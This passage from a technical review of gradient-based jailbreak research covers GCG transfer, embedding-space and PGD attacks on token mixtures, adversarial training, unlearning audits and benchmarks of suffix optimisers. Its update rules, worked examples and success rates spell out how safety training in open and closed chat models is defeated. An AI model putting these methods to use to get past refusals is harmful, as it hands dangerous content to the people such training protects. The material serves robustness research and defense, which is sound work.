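| Any success among these suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the last row, which has the best-known figures, a request counts as a success if any of four suffixes worked, either one of the three short ones or the long one made by joining them. No single suffix succeeded on more than 34.5% of requests to GPT-4. PaLM 2's replies also varied, and Zou and colleagues counted a suffix as successful if any of eight replies was harmful. Its 66.0% success rate therefore reflects up to 32 attempts per request.

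Other parts of the paper give different figures. One passage gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, and the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two models together. Zou and colleagues don't explain the differences, which are small for GPT-3.5 but larger for GPT-4, where the attack worked on more than half of the requests by one figure but not by another.

Joining the suffixes greatly raised the success rate on GPT-3.5 but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to parse such a long string and replied with a request for clarification. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording by hand each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of the reworded requests succeeded. Success evidently depends on both the suffix and the wording of the request, but GCG optimises only the suffix.

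A lower loss on the open models didn't always mean better transfer. In the run on four models, the success rate on closed models rose during the first half of the search and then began to fall, even though the loss kept falling slowly. Zou and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting to peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco that other models don't share.

The large differences between companies may have little to do with how well each had aligned its models. Vicuna's developers trained it on replies from ChatGPT, and adversarial images transfer well between a model and a copy trained on its outputs, so Vicuna's training could explain the high rate on GPT-3.5. Claude's chat interface also seemed to have a filter that blocked some requests before they reached the model. Zou and colleagues suggested testing the effect of Vicuna's training by attacking models trained on the outputs of Claude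 and GPT-4. Liu and colleagues cite later work in which models trained on human preferences resisted transferred suffixes, so even the 2023 results on open models may not carry over to others.

Zou and colleagues informed OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before publishing. On the paper's website, they wrote that the companies would probably block some of the exact strings, but that the method could produce a virtually unlimited number of new ones.

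## Attacks on embeddings instead of tokens, 2023 to 2026

GCG takes a lot of compute because it has to produce tokens. Someone who runs an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights) on their own computer doesn't need tokens. They can skip the embedding matrix, feed vectors straight into the model's first layer, and optimise those vectors with ordinary gradient steps.

### Soft prompts

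The idea comes from a method for adapting models to new tasks. In *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021) kept a language model's weights fixed, added a few vectors to the input, and trained only those vectors by backpropagation. The trained vectors are called a soft prompt, or continuous prompt. In models with billions of weights, soft prompts worked about as well as training all the weights.

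A soft prompt can be very short. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) reports that in the largest model, with 11 billion weights, five vectors did as well as 150 on a standard set of language tasks. An embedding-space attack optimises vectors in the same way, but to get a reply the model would normally refuse to give.

### The attack

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, first described this attack on chat models, and Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024), in *Soft Prompt Threats*, tested it at length. The update rule is

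aₜ₊₁ = aₜ − α · sign(∇ₐL(F(e ‖ aₜ), y))

Here e stands for the embeddings of the user's request, a stands for the adversarial vectors, and ‖ joins the two. F is the model, y is the target prefix, such as "Sure, here is a guide", and L is the cross-entropy loss on that prefix. If one vector is (0.4, −0.2) and its gradient is (0.03, −2), a step with α = 0.001 changes it to (0.399, −0.199).

The attack is PGD without the projection, so it has no norm limit and never moves the vectors back to tokens. It updates all the vectors at once, while GCG changes one token per step. Schwinn and colleagues used 1, 5 or 20 vectors, starting from the embeddings of exclamation marks. They left the request's embeddings unchanged because altering them risked making the replies worse.

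### Success rates and cost

The researchers attacked Llama-2, Vicuna, Mistral-7B and LlamaGuard with the harmful requests from AdvBench. Only the first two are chat models. This version of Mistral had no safety training, and LlamaGuard classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. The table gives the results for Llama-2, the hardest of the four to attack. For the last two rows, the researchers optimised a single set of vectors on 130 requests and tested it on the other 390.

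| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request, when the target prefix first appears | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| One request, at any check during the search | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| New requests, final vectors | 89.7% | 89.0% | 66.9% |
| New requests, at any check during the search | 98.5% | 100% | 99.0% |

The 100% figure allows up to 20 attempts, because the researchers ran 200 steps and checked the reply after every tenth. The 68.5% figure is fairer to compare with GCG's 56% on single requests to Llama-2. The final result on new requests was worse with 20 vectors than with one, probably because more vectors can fit the 130 training requests too closely.

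Two details of the evaluation make the exact figures uncertain. According to the paper's appendix, the model wrote 100 tokens after the request, the vectors and the target. If the researchers supplied the target themselves, it may account for some of the success, since starting the model's reply with an agreeable opening is itself an attack, known as prefilling. They also counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, whether or not it answered the request. Their list of twelve requests that never succeeded on Mistral suggests that this check also counted some successes as failures. All twelve contain "illegal" or "legally", so the check may have treated those words as signs of a refusal when the reply merely repeated the request.

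The attack takes very little computation, needing nine steps on average to get the target prefix for a single request. Nine forward and backward passes take about as much computation as 27 forward passes, while a full GCG run takes the equivalent of about 257,500. The real gap is probably smaller, because a GCG run can continue after it has found a working suffix. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a way to reduce the computation for embedding attacks further by predicting the gradient from a layer partway through the model.

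### Who could use it

To attack embeddings, the attacker must have the model's weights and control the program that runs it. A chat service accepts text, and no text produces the optimised vectors. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, note that even among open models, only some accept embeddings as input. The vectors also don't transfer to models with a different embedding space.

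Schwinn and colleagues argued in 2023 that the threat is still real, because someone who wants a network of fake social media accounts or instructions for writing malware can use an open model instead of a commercial one.

But an attacker who has the weights could also fine-tune the model until it stops refusing. Schwinn and colleagues responded to this objection by comparing fine-tuning with the embedding attack on Llama-2. Fifty steps of fine-tuning on 100 harmful conversations gave a success rate of 88.8% on the 390 test requests. The embedding attack reached the same rate after 30 steps and 93.6% after 90. It also used less memory and needed no examples of harmful replies, only requests and target prefixes.

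This shows that the embedding attack is an alternative to fine-tuning that needs little compute, but the comparison favours it somewhat. The researchers optimised the vectors on requests from the same benchmark they used for testing, while the fine-tuning data came from elsewhere. They also gave no results for more than 50 steps of fine-tuning. Most attackers could already afford fine-tuning, so the embedding attack adds little to what they can do and matters more as a research tool.

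### Recovering unlearned information

Researchers have used embedding attacks to test unlearning, further training meant to remove particular information from a model. Schwinn and colleagues attacked a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. They wrote 55 questions with GPT-4's help and optimised vectors to make the model begin its reply by agreeing to answer, without including the answer in the target text. For a question about Harry's godfather, the target would be something like "Yes, Harry's godfather is".

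They also tried reading out answers from the model's intermediate layers. The table gives the share of questions for which the right answer appeared at least once.

| Model and method | Replies per question | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-2, question alone | 1 | 34.5% |
| Unlearned model, question alone | 1 | 3.6% |
| Unlearned model, random sampling | 100 | 27.8% |
| Unlearned model, best embedding attack, last layer | 100 | 25.5% |
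| Unlearned model, best embedding attack, all layers | 100 from each layer | 30.9% |

The attack almost restored the original model's score, but it had at least 100 attempts per question and the original model had one. Sampling 100 replies without the attack did about as well. The attack did make individual replies more accurate. Of the replies that began with the target, 9.7% were correct, compared with 3.6% of the sampled ones. So the unlearned model still had some of the information, but most of the recovery in the table may come from repeated attempts.

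The researchers ran a second test on TOFU, a dataset about invented authors whom no model could know from ordinary training data. They trained Llama-2 on the dataset, then used two methods to make it forget 1% of what it had learned. The attack, whose target was always "Sure, the answer is", raised the word overlap between the model's best reply and the right answer from 0.28 or less to between 0.49 and 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. Choosing the best of many replies raises this score even for a model that is guessing, and measuring that effect would require attacking a model that had never seen TOFU.

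Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, compared models before and after unlearning with a model that had never been trained on the dataset. They optimised vectors until the model produced the right answer, and counted how many vectors this took. With Llama-2, the average was 3.07 for the model never trained on the dataset, 2.95 for the one trained on it, and between 3.06 and 3.40 after seven kinds of unlearning. None of the differences was statistically significant, so the attack couldn't be used to distinguish a model that had unlearned a fact from one that had never been trained on it.

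Chen and colleagues, however, used the answer itself as the target, so the vectors could simply encode it. The criticism applies to any audit that optimises for the forgotten text, but it doesn't refute the Harry Potter result, because Schwinn and colleagues left the answer out of the target and their vectors couldn't encode it in the same way.

### What a successful attack shows about text

Chen and colleagues also optimised vectors to make a model output random characters. One vector was enough for 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400, though the researchers tried only five strings of each length.

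No single token could do this for every string. There are 94¹⁵⁰, or about 10²⁹⁶, strings of 150 characters drawn from a set of 94. A model that always picks the most probable next token gives only one output per prompt, so with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, an attacker would need prompts of up to 66 tokens to have a different prompt for each string. One vector of several thousand numbers can hold far more information than one token, so its success is weak evidence of what a token in the same position could achieve.

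Every 20-token suffix is also a sequence of 20 embedding vectors, so if no 20 vectors could make a model comply with a request, no 20-token suffix could either. But a successful embedding attack, like one that uses adversarial images, doesn't show that any text would have the same effect. Text searches, by contrast, give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, as *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) points out.

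An attacker is unlikely to turn the vectors back into a working text prompt by replacing each one with its nearest token. Khashabi and colleagues showed that, apart from some unusual cases, infinitely many continuous prompts have the same nearest text, so that text doesn't determine what a prompt does.

Embedding attacks can still help predict how well text attacks will do. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) ran six text attacks on 33 open models. The text attacks took an average of 1,731 seconds per request, while an embedding attack took about five seconds and its success rate predicted the combined success rate of the six well.

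But sending the harmful requests unchanged was a simpler and better way to rank models from most to least robust. It took a second per request and gave a rank correlation of 0.94 with the text attacks across model families, compared with at most 0.90 for embedding attacks and prefilling. Embedding attacks ranked the models better only when the test used fewer than about 50 requests.

### Training against embedding attacks

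Adversarial training, which had made image classifiers more robust, runs an attack at every training step and trains the model to resist it. This takes a lot of compute if the attack is GCG. R2D2, a 2024 method that trains on GCG suffixes, needs 2,570 passes through the model to compute one adversarial example.

Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the suffix with a small change δ to the embeddings of the request. Ten steps of PGD find the δ that makes a harmful reply most probable. The training then minimises

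−log p(safe reply | e + δ) + log p(harmful reply | e + δ) − log p(good answer | ordinary request)

The first two terms train the model to refuse despite the perturbation, and the third keeps it useful by training it on ordinary conversations. This method is called CAT. A variant called CAPO drops the third term and instead discourages the model from moving too far from its original behaviour.

| | R2D2 | CAT | CAPO |
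|---|---|---|---|
| Passes per adversarial example | 2,570 | 20 | 20 |
| Passes in the whole training | 165,632,000 | 234,000 | 552,960 |
| Time per update of the weights | 1,567.8 s | 3.2 s | 3.2 s |

The paper's headline figure of 299 times less computation compares R2D2 with CAPO. By the same count, CAT used about 700 times less.

Unlike the attack by Schwinn and colleagues, this one limits how far each embedding can move, to at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding norm. A text attack replaces whole tokens, which usually moves the embeddings much further, so it wasn't obvious that the training would help against text attacks.

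Training with CAT or CAPO did make models harder to attack. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model rewrites the request, succeeded 40% of the time against the R2D2 model and 10% against the same type of model trained with CAT. A small Microsoft model trained with CAPO resisted GCG, PAIR and a third attack every time, but the test had only 40 requests, so the true success rate of the attacks could be as high as about 7%. Fine-tuning another model with CAPO but without the perturbations gave no protection, so the perturbations were evidently necessary.

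Xhonneux and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. But the p-value they report (0.0075) is what a correlation this high would give with only four data points.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, tested CAT on more models, using five replies to each of 100 harmful requests. They measured usefulness by how often another language model preferred each model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model. Each table cell gives the figures before and after CAT.

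| Model | GCG success | PAIR success | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% | 64.4% → 7.8% | 76.9% → 36.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% | 56.0% → 12.2% | 91.0% → 15.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0% → 23.6% | 24.2% → 13.4% | 86.7% → 67.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% | 41.8% → 5.0% | 86.0% → 45.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% | 46.2% → 15.2% | 91.1% → 77.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8% → 18.0% | 21.0% → 4.4% | 64.0% → 41.8% |

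Averaged over the six models, GCG's success rate fell from 54% to 14%, but the preference rate also fell, from 83% to 47%. Mistral had the second-largest drop in GCG's success rate, after Vicuna, and by far the largest loss of usefulness. Some of its apparent robustness may be because it had become bad at answering anything. The protection also varied by attack. GCQ, another search over suffixes, succeeded slightly more often against Llama-2 after the training (8.0%) than before it (5.6%).

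A model can also learn to refuse requests because of how they are phrased. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model refused "Tell me a story" but agreed when asked "Could you please tell me a story?" The same rewording also got it to comply with harmful requests. Most of the harmful requests in the training data were blunt commands. The researchers saw signs of the same problem in their own models, though these refused far fewer harmless requests than R2D2 did.

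### Why the protection carries over

Fu and Wang looked for an explanation in a much simpler model, a one-layer linear transformer that reads N worked examples of a regression problem and predicts the answer to a new one. The attacker changes M of the examples by up to ρ each. They proved that after adversarial training on the embeddings with a limit of ε, the error under attack is at most of the order of

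(1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σᵢσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴)

plus a constant. The σᵢ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest. A larger ε makes the denominator larger and so lowers the bound. The intuition is that any change to an input reaches the rest of the model as a change to its embedding, which is what the model trained against.

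This is suggestive at best for chat models. The proof uses continuous inputs, so the theory doesn't model jumps between tokens. The singular values are those of the trained matrix and may change with ε. A lower upper bound also doesn't guarantee a lower error.

The formula also suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang modified CAT to penalize the variance of these values. With the penalty, Vicuna's answers were preferred 65.1% of the time instead of 36.7%, while GCG's success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But they also reduced the weight on the adversarial part of the loss from 0.5 to 0.1, which could by itself explain the improvement. When they varied the strength of the penalty, the results showed no clear trend.

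Other adversarial training methods perturb the vectors in intermediate layers, according to *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026). *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, a 2025 method that adds some token attacks to the embedding perturbations and improves on CAT in about the same running time.

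## Projected gradient descent on token probabilities, 2024 to 2025

An embedding attack can move its vectors anywhere, so the resulting vectors usually don't correspond to any text. GBDA had allowed only mixtures of actual tokens, but it mostly failed on chat models. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, kept the mixtures and optimised them with PGD, the standard attack on images. They wanted an attack that, unlike GCG, took little enough compute to use in large evaluations and adversarial training.

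### The simplex projection

For each position in the suffix, the attack stores one weight per token in the vocabulary. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all such weight vectors is called the simplex, and with three tokens it is a triangle with a one-hot vector at each corner. As in GBDA, the model's input at each position is the weighted average of the token embeddings.

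A gradient step can make weights negative or change their total. PGD therefore moves the result s to the nearest point of the simplex:

pᵢ = max(sᵢ − ψ, 0)

The number ψ is the same for every token and makes the new weights add up to 1.

Suppose a gradient step gives (0.9, 0.4, −0.1). The third entry is negative, so it becomes 0. The first two add up to 1.3 and have to lose 0.3 between them, so ψ is 0.15 and the projection gives (0.75, 0.25, 0). With a full vocabulary, the algorithm sorts the entries to find out how many stay above zero. (The formula for ψ in the 2024 paper lacks a pair of brackets.)

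The projection sets some token weights to exactly zero, which a softmax never does. In one example on Falcon, an open model with a vocabulary of about 65,000 tokens, PGD left about ten tokens with nonzero weight at each position. A token at zero can return if a later gradient step makes its entry large enough.

### Limiting the spread

Even a mixture of two tokens can behave unlike either of them. Geisler and colleagues therefore added a second projection, which limits how spread out the weights are. They measured the spread with the Gini index:

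1 − Σᵢ pᵢ²

The index is 0 for a one-hot vector, 0.5 for two tokens with equal weights, and close to 1 for weights spread evenly over the vocabulary. If it exceeds a limit S, the projection moves the weights away from c, the even mixture of the k tokens that still have weight:

p′ = c + R · (p − c)/‖p − c‖, with R = √(1 − S − 1/k)

The weights (0.75, 0.25, 0) have an index of 0.375. With a limit of 0.18, the projection moves them 1.6 times as far from (0.5, 0.5, 0), which gives (0.9, 0.1, 0) and an index of 0.18. With more tokens, this move can make some weights negative. PGD then repeats the simplex projection, which may leave the index above the limit until later steps lower it. The published pseudocode seems to reverse the condition for moving the weights, since it would leave over-spread weights unchanged, so this example follows the stated aim instead.

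The limit can change which token the search ends on. In the earlier example of discretisation error, an equal mixture of A and B had a loss of 0. The best single token was D, with a loss of 0.32, while A and B each had a loss of 0.5. With a limit of 0.18, one token must have at least 90% of the weight. A mixture that is mostly A or mostly B then has a loss of at least 0.32, while 90% D and 10% A has a loss of 0.26. The best mixtures are now mostly D, although gradient steps may still get stuck near A or B.

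### From weights back to text

After every step, PGD picks the token with the largest weight at each position and measures the loss of the resulting suffix. It returns the best suffix from any step. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper from the same group, explains that after 100 steps without improvement, the search restarts from its best suffix or, half the time, from one that has done well on another request in the same batch.

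As with "juicy" in GBDA, the tokeniser may split the written text into different tokens from the ones the attack chose. If the attack chooses "foot" followed by "ball", the tokeniser may turn "football" into a single token. The suffix is then one token shorter, and the loss the attack measured no longer applies.

The check is to write the tokens out as text, tokenise the text again and measure the loss on the result:

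suffix = encode(decode(heaviest tokens))

The GCG version in the same paper instead discards any candidate that changes in this round trip, unless all of them do. GCG can do this because it has hundreds of candidates per step, while PGD has only one. The check ensures that PGD records the right loss, but the gradient is still computed on the mixture and does not reflect how tokens will merge.

### PGD compared with GCG

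A PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass on the mixture and a forward pass on the chosen tokens. Together these take about as much computation as four forward passes, compared with 515 for a GCG step with 512 candidates. But every GCG step changes the suffix, while many PGD steps only shift the weights without changing which tokens have the highest weight.

Geisler and colleagues tested the attacks on 100 harmful requests, using Vicuna-7B and two versions of Falcon-7B on an A100 chip. These are the results for Vicuna:

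| Attack | Steps per second | Success after 60 seconds per request |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.2 | 87% |
| GCG | 0.3 | 83% |
| GBDA | 29.3 | 40% |

"Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent" reported that PGD matched GCG's results with as little as a tenth of the computation. However, PGD attacked 25 requests in parallel, and its reported time per request is the total divided by 25. Someone with a single request would gain less. Limited memory also restricted GCG to a batch size of 256 on Vicuna, half the number of candidates that Zou and colleagues used.

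The four-point lead in success rate is too small to mean much with 100 requests. Geisler and colleagues had also tuned PGD on this model with 50 of those requests, and they counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

The 2025 paper has a larger comparison, which uses 200 requests from HarmBench and a trained classifier to judge the replies. The figures below are for the usual target prefix.

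| Model | GCG | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 56% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 54% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 17% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 57% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 87% |

GCG averages 55% and PGD 54%, and neither attack is reliably better on a given model. PGD used far less computation, even though it ran for 5,000 steps and GCG for 500. PGD also had more tokens to optimize, with 25 before the request and 25 after it, while GCG had a 20-token suffix.

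### Exponentiated gradient descent

PGD subtracts the gradient and then has to repair the weights. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models using Exponentiated Gradient Descent*, multiplied the weights instead:

xᵢ ← xᵢ exp(−ηgᵢ) / Σⱼ xⱼ exp(−ηgⱼ)

Here gᵢ is the gradient for token i and η is the step size. The exponential is always positive, so no weight can become negative, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. The table shows one step with η = 1.

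| Weight | Gradient | exp(−gradient) | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.718 | 1.359 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 0.300 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.368 | 0.074 | 0.04 |

With the same gradient and step size, PGD would get (1.5, 0.3, −0.8) and project it to (1, 0, 0).

Because multiplication never reduces a weight to zero, this method needs another way to concentrate the weights. Biswas and colleagues reported that the discretisation error stayed large even with the entropy projection, so they added two terms to the loss. One is the negative logarithm of the heaviest token's weight, which falls as that weight grows. The other involves the entropy of the weights, a measure of their spread. As written, this second term favours spreading the weights out, so the first is presumably the one that concentrates them. With both terms, the heaviest tokens had clearly larger weights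 on average.

They also proved that the plain update converges to a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth enough and the steps are small. The proof doesn't cover the version they ran, which used the Adam optimiser to adjust the step for each weight. It also concerns the loss of the mixture, which may be much lower than the loss of the final tokens.

The tests ran 50 requests from each of four datasets on five open models with about 7 billion weights each, using a single RTX A6000 GPU. A reply counted as harmful if one model classified it as harmful and another gave it a score above 5. The tests also included the embedding attack of Schwinn and colleagues, with each vector replaced by its nearest token at the end.

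| Model | GCG | PGD | Embedding attack, nearest tokens | Exponentiated gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 13.5% | 8.5% | 6.0% | 20.5% |
| Vicuna | 25.5% | 29.5% | 19.0% | 31.5% |
| Mistral | 49.5% | 46.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| Falcon | 47.5% | 25.0% | 19.5% | 50.5% |
| MPT | 43.0% | 24.5% | 20.5% | 45.5% |

Exponentiated gradient descent did best on every model and was the fastest for the same number of steps, while GCG was by far the slowest. But it beat GCG by only five or six requests out of 200 on Falcon and MPT, and with a stricter score threshold of 10, GCG was ahead on MPT (42% to 39%). Biswas and colleagues don't describe a tokenisation check, so some of their successful suffixes might fail when typed as text.

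In tests by Biswas and colleagues, PGD did much worse than in the tests by Geisler's group, which developed it, and trailed GCG on four of the five models. Biswas and colleagues wrote their own version because they had no public code. They set its step size to 0.01, while Geisler's group used 0.11 in its 2025 paper. The low scores may be due to the settings as much as the method.

### Why PGD beat GBDA

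GBDA did much worse than PGD, although both mix token embeddings. Geisler and colleagues suggest that the reason is how GBDA uses randomness. At a low temperature, each noisy sample is close to one-hot, but the probabilities behind the samples can remain spread over many tokens. PGD adds no noise, and its projections act directly on the token weights.

An ablation study on Vicuna tested which parts of PGD mattered by removing some of them and measuring the loss. One of these parts was the flexible suffix length, which gives each position a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the model attends to it, and the model ignores a position set to 0.

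| Version of PGD | Loss (with standard error) |
|---|---|
| Simplex projection only | 0.092 ± 0.014 |
| With flexible length | 0.085 ± 0.010 |
| With flexible length and entropy projection | 0.078 ± 0.009 |

The differences are small compared with the standard errors, so the evidence that the entropy projection helps is weak. Geisler and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement over GBDA came from the relaxation itself, which optimises weights on the simplex.

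One possible reason is that the softmax in GBDA weakens the gradient for unlikely tokens. Leaving the noise aside, the derivative with respect to token i's score is

πᵢ (gᵢ − Σⱼ πⱼgⱼ)

where π is the vector of weights. If a token has a weight of 0.001, its derivative is multiplied by 0.001, however much the token would help. PGD uses gᵢ directly. Exponentiated gradient descent multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on gᵢ, so a useful token with a tiny weight can grow exponentially over a few steps. Adam would offset some of GBDA's disadvantage by enlarging steps where gradients are consistently small.

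GBDA's reputation may also be partly due to how Zou and colleagues tested it in 2023. They ran it for 500 steps, the same number as GCG, although a GBDA step takes far less computation. It succeeded on 4% of single requests to Vicuna. Geisler and colleagues tried 256 configurations of GBDA and ran it for about 1,760 steps, and its success rate was 40%. The two tests differed in other ways, but more steps and better tuning probably explain part of the increase.

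There is less evidence about PEZ, which Geisler and colleagues didn't test. Biswas and colleagues tested neither PEZ nor GBDA. PEZ computes every gradient at actual tokens, so it never tests how the model responds to a mixture of tokens.

### Tests by other researchers

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) compared PGD, GBDA and GCG on a harmless task. They told the model Qwen2.5-7B to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of numbers. Each optimiser then searched for a system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) that made the same model likely to produce those numbers.

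| Prompt | Loss on new sequences |
|---|---|
| None | 0.523 |
| Found by GCG | 0.470 |
| Found by PGD | 0.461 |
| Found by GBDA | 0.452 |
| The original instruction | 0.410 |

Both relaxations, PGD and GBDA, reached a lower loss than GCG. GBDA did better than PGD, the reverse of what Geisler and colleagues had found. None of the three methods found a prompt that named the animal in any of 20 runs.

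This task has no refusals to overcome, so the ranking may not apply to jailbreaks. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared 14 optimisers on jailbreaks and found GBDA and PEZ near the bottom, but they didn't test PGD or exponentiated gradient descent.

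## How much the gradient helps the search, 2024 to 2026

GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist tokens, and nearly all of its computation goes to measuring the true loss of 512 candidates per step. So it might work mainly because it tries so many suffixes, in which case a shortlist of random tokens would work almost as well.

How much a shortlist can help depends on how rare useful swaps are. If one swap in 100 would lower the loss by a worthwhile amount, a batch of 512 random swaps contains at least one of these 99.4% of the time, so the gradient can add almost nothing. If only one swap in 1,000 is useful, a random batch contains one 40% of the time, and drawing the batch from a shortlist on which useful swaps are three times as common raises this to 79%. The gradient may therefore matter little early in a search, when many swaps help, and more once the easy improvements have run out.

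### Gradient rank and actual improvement

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) checked how well the gradient's ranking of swaps matches the swaps' real effects. Their aim was to learn what certain features inside a language model respond to, rather than to attack it. A feature is a direction in the model's internal vectors, identified by a separate network called a sparse autoencoder. A feature's activation measures how strongly it is present at the last token of a prompt. The search is for the prompt with the highest activation, so GCG can run with the negative activation as its loss.

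The model was Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. For each of 50 features, the researchers revisited the saved prompts from the best and worst of six earlier GCG runs. At each prompt, they tried 64 new swaps drawn from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient scores, and 64 more using tokens with high probability under the model at that position. They recorded which swaps raised the activation and how those swaps ranked by gradient score. They also looked at tokens drawn at random from the whole vocabulary.

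- Within the shortlist, a token's rank made little difference to whether it helped. Tokens near the bottom improved the prompt almost as often as tokens near the top.
- The size of the improvement did depend on rank. The best-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.
- Across the whole vocabulary, tokens with better gradient scores helped more often.
- Many helpful tokens that the model considered likely had mediocre or very poor gradient scores. The ones at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting.

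The first result is less damaging to GCG than it sounds, because GCG keeps only the best swap in each batch, so one large improvement helps more than ten tiny ones. The gradient seems useful for choosing which tokens to shortlist and for catching some of the largest gains, but poor at ranking the rest. This agrees fairly well with Su and colleagues' finding on document search, where the top prediction was rarely the best swap but the top ten often included it. It also suggests that GCG wastes some information by sampling evenly from its shortlist.

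Chance also had a large effect. When Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG three times from the same starting prompt, the gap between the best and worst results was typically 20% of the highest activation found in a large collection of text. A single run of each optimiser is therefore a poor way to compare them.

They also compared GCG with BEAST, a beam search that uses no gradients and builds a prompt by adding tokens the model considers likely. BEAST produced higher activation than GCG on 43.6% of 486 features. GCG did better on features in the early layers, and BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Their own method, ADAPT, starts with a beam search and then mixes gradient-guided token swaps with swaps the model considers likely. It beat GCG on 70.4% of the features.

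These findings may not apply to jailbreaks. A feature may respond to one particular token, and the gradient at an unrelated token need not point towards it. Cardoso and colleagues compare the task to looking for a needle in a haystack. In a jailbreak, almost any token swap probably changes the probability of the target prefix at least slightly, so the gradient should be more informative. But that probability comes from the model's last layer, and GCG did worse on late layers.

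### Fourteen optimisers with the same compute

In June 2026, Ben-Tov and Sharif ran a controlled comparison of 14 optimisers on jailbreaks, using TROPT, their open-source toolkit for text optimisers. The target models were Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. Each optimiser started from random tokens and searched for a 20-token suffix that made a given target prefix more probable. It ran 45 times on each model, once for each combination of 15 harmful instructions and three random seeds.

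Each run could use up to 3 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations, roughly as many as one original GCG run used. For each run, the researchers ranked the optimisers from 1 to 14 by the lowest loss each had reached, then averaged each optimiser's ranks across runs.

Counting operations is fairer than timing runs, because programming alone can greatly change the running time. Ben-Tov and Sharif compared their version of GCG with nanoGCG, a popular version, at the same settings. The average final losses were close (0.597 and 0.633), but their version took about 60 minutes per run and nanoGCG took about 149.

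| Optimiser | How it chooses swaps | Losses measured per step | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Gradient shortlist, with small changes to GCG's sampling | 128 | about 3 |
| MAC | Gradient shortlist, using a gradient blended with those from earlier steps | 256 | about 3.5 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist | 512 | about 5 |
| RAL | As PAL, but with random numbers in place of the gradient | 32 | about 5 |
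| HotFlip | The swap with the best gradient score | None before the swap | last |

HotFlip was significantly worse than every other optimiser. The continuous relaxations GBDA and PEZ also did badly, as did two beam searches, BEAST and AdvDecoding. The beam searches stop once the suffix is complete and used less than a tenth of the allowed computation, which may help explain their poor results. GBDA and PEZ used all the allowed computation, but with settings from their original papers. Tuning probably helped GBDA in the tests by Geisler and colleagues, so it might have ranked higher here if it had been tuned.

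The benchmark's comparison of HotFlip and RAL shows that, for jailbreaks, measuring the loss matters more than estimating it from the gradient. HotFlip picks each swap from the gradient alone, without first measuring the loss it would produce, while RAL uses no gradient and measures the loss for every swap it considers. RAL did as well as GCG. HotFlip came last, even though its steps take so little compute that it can run tens of thousands of them.

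The ranks are based on loss, not on whether the model gave a harmful answer. But when Ben-Tov and Sharif had a trained classifier score the replies, the optimisers with better ranks were generally also more successful (a rank correlation of −0.88, negative because a lower rank is better).

Ranks also don't show how large a difference is. MAC ranked about one and a half places ahead of GCG here. In a separate test on three older models, *TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that MAC succeeded on 100%, 56% and 94% of requests, and GCG on 98%, 54% and 92%.

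### Whether PAL's lead comes from the gradient

PAL and RAL are the closest the benchmark comes to comparing the same search with and without a gradient, and PAL ranked about two places higher on average. That difference is significant by Ben-Tov and Sharif's calculation, which requires mean ranks to be more than 1.48 apart. But the comparison has two weaknesses, so the gap may not reflect the effect of the gradient alone.

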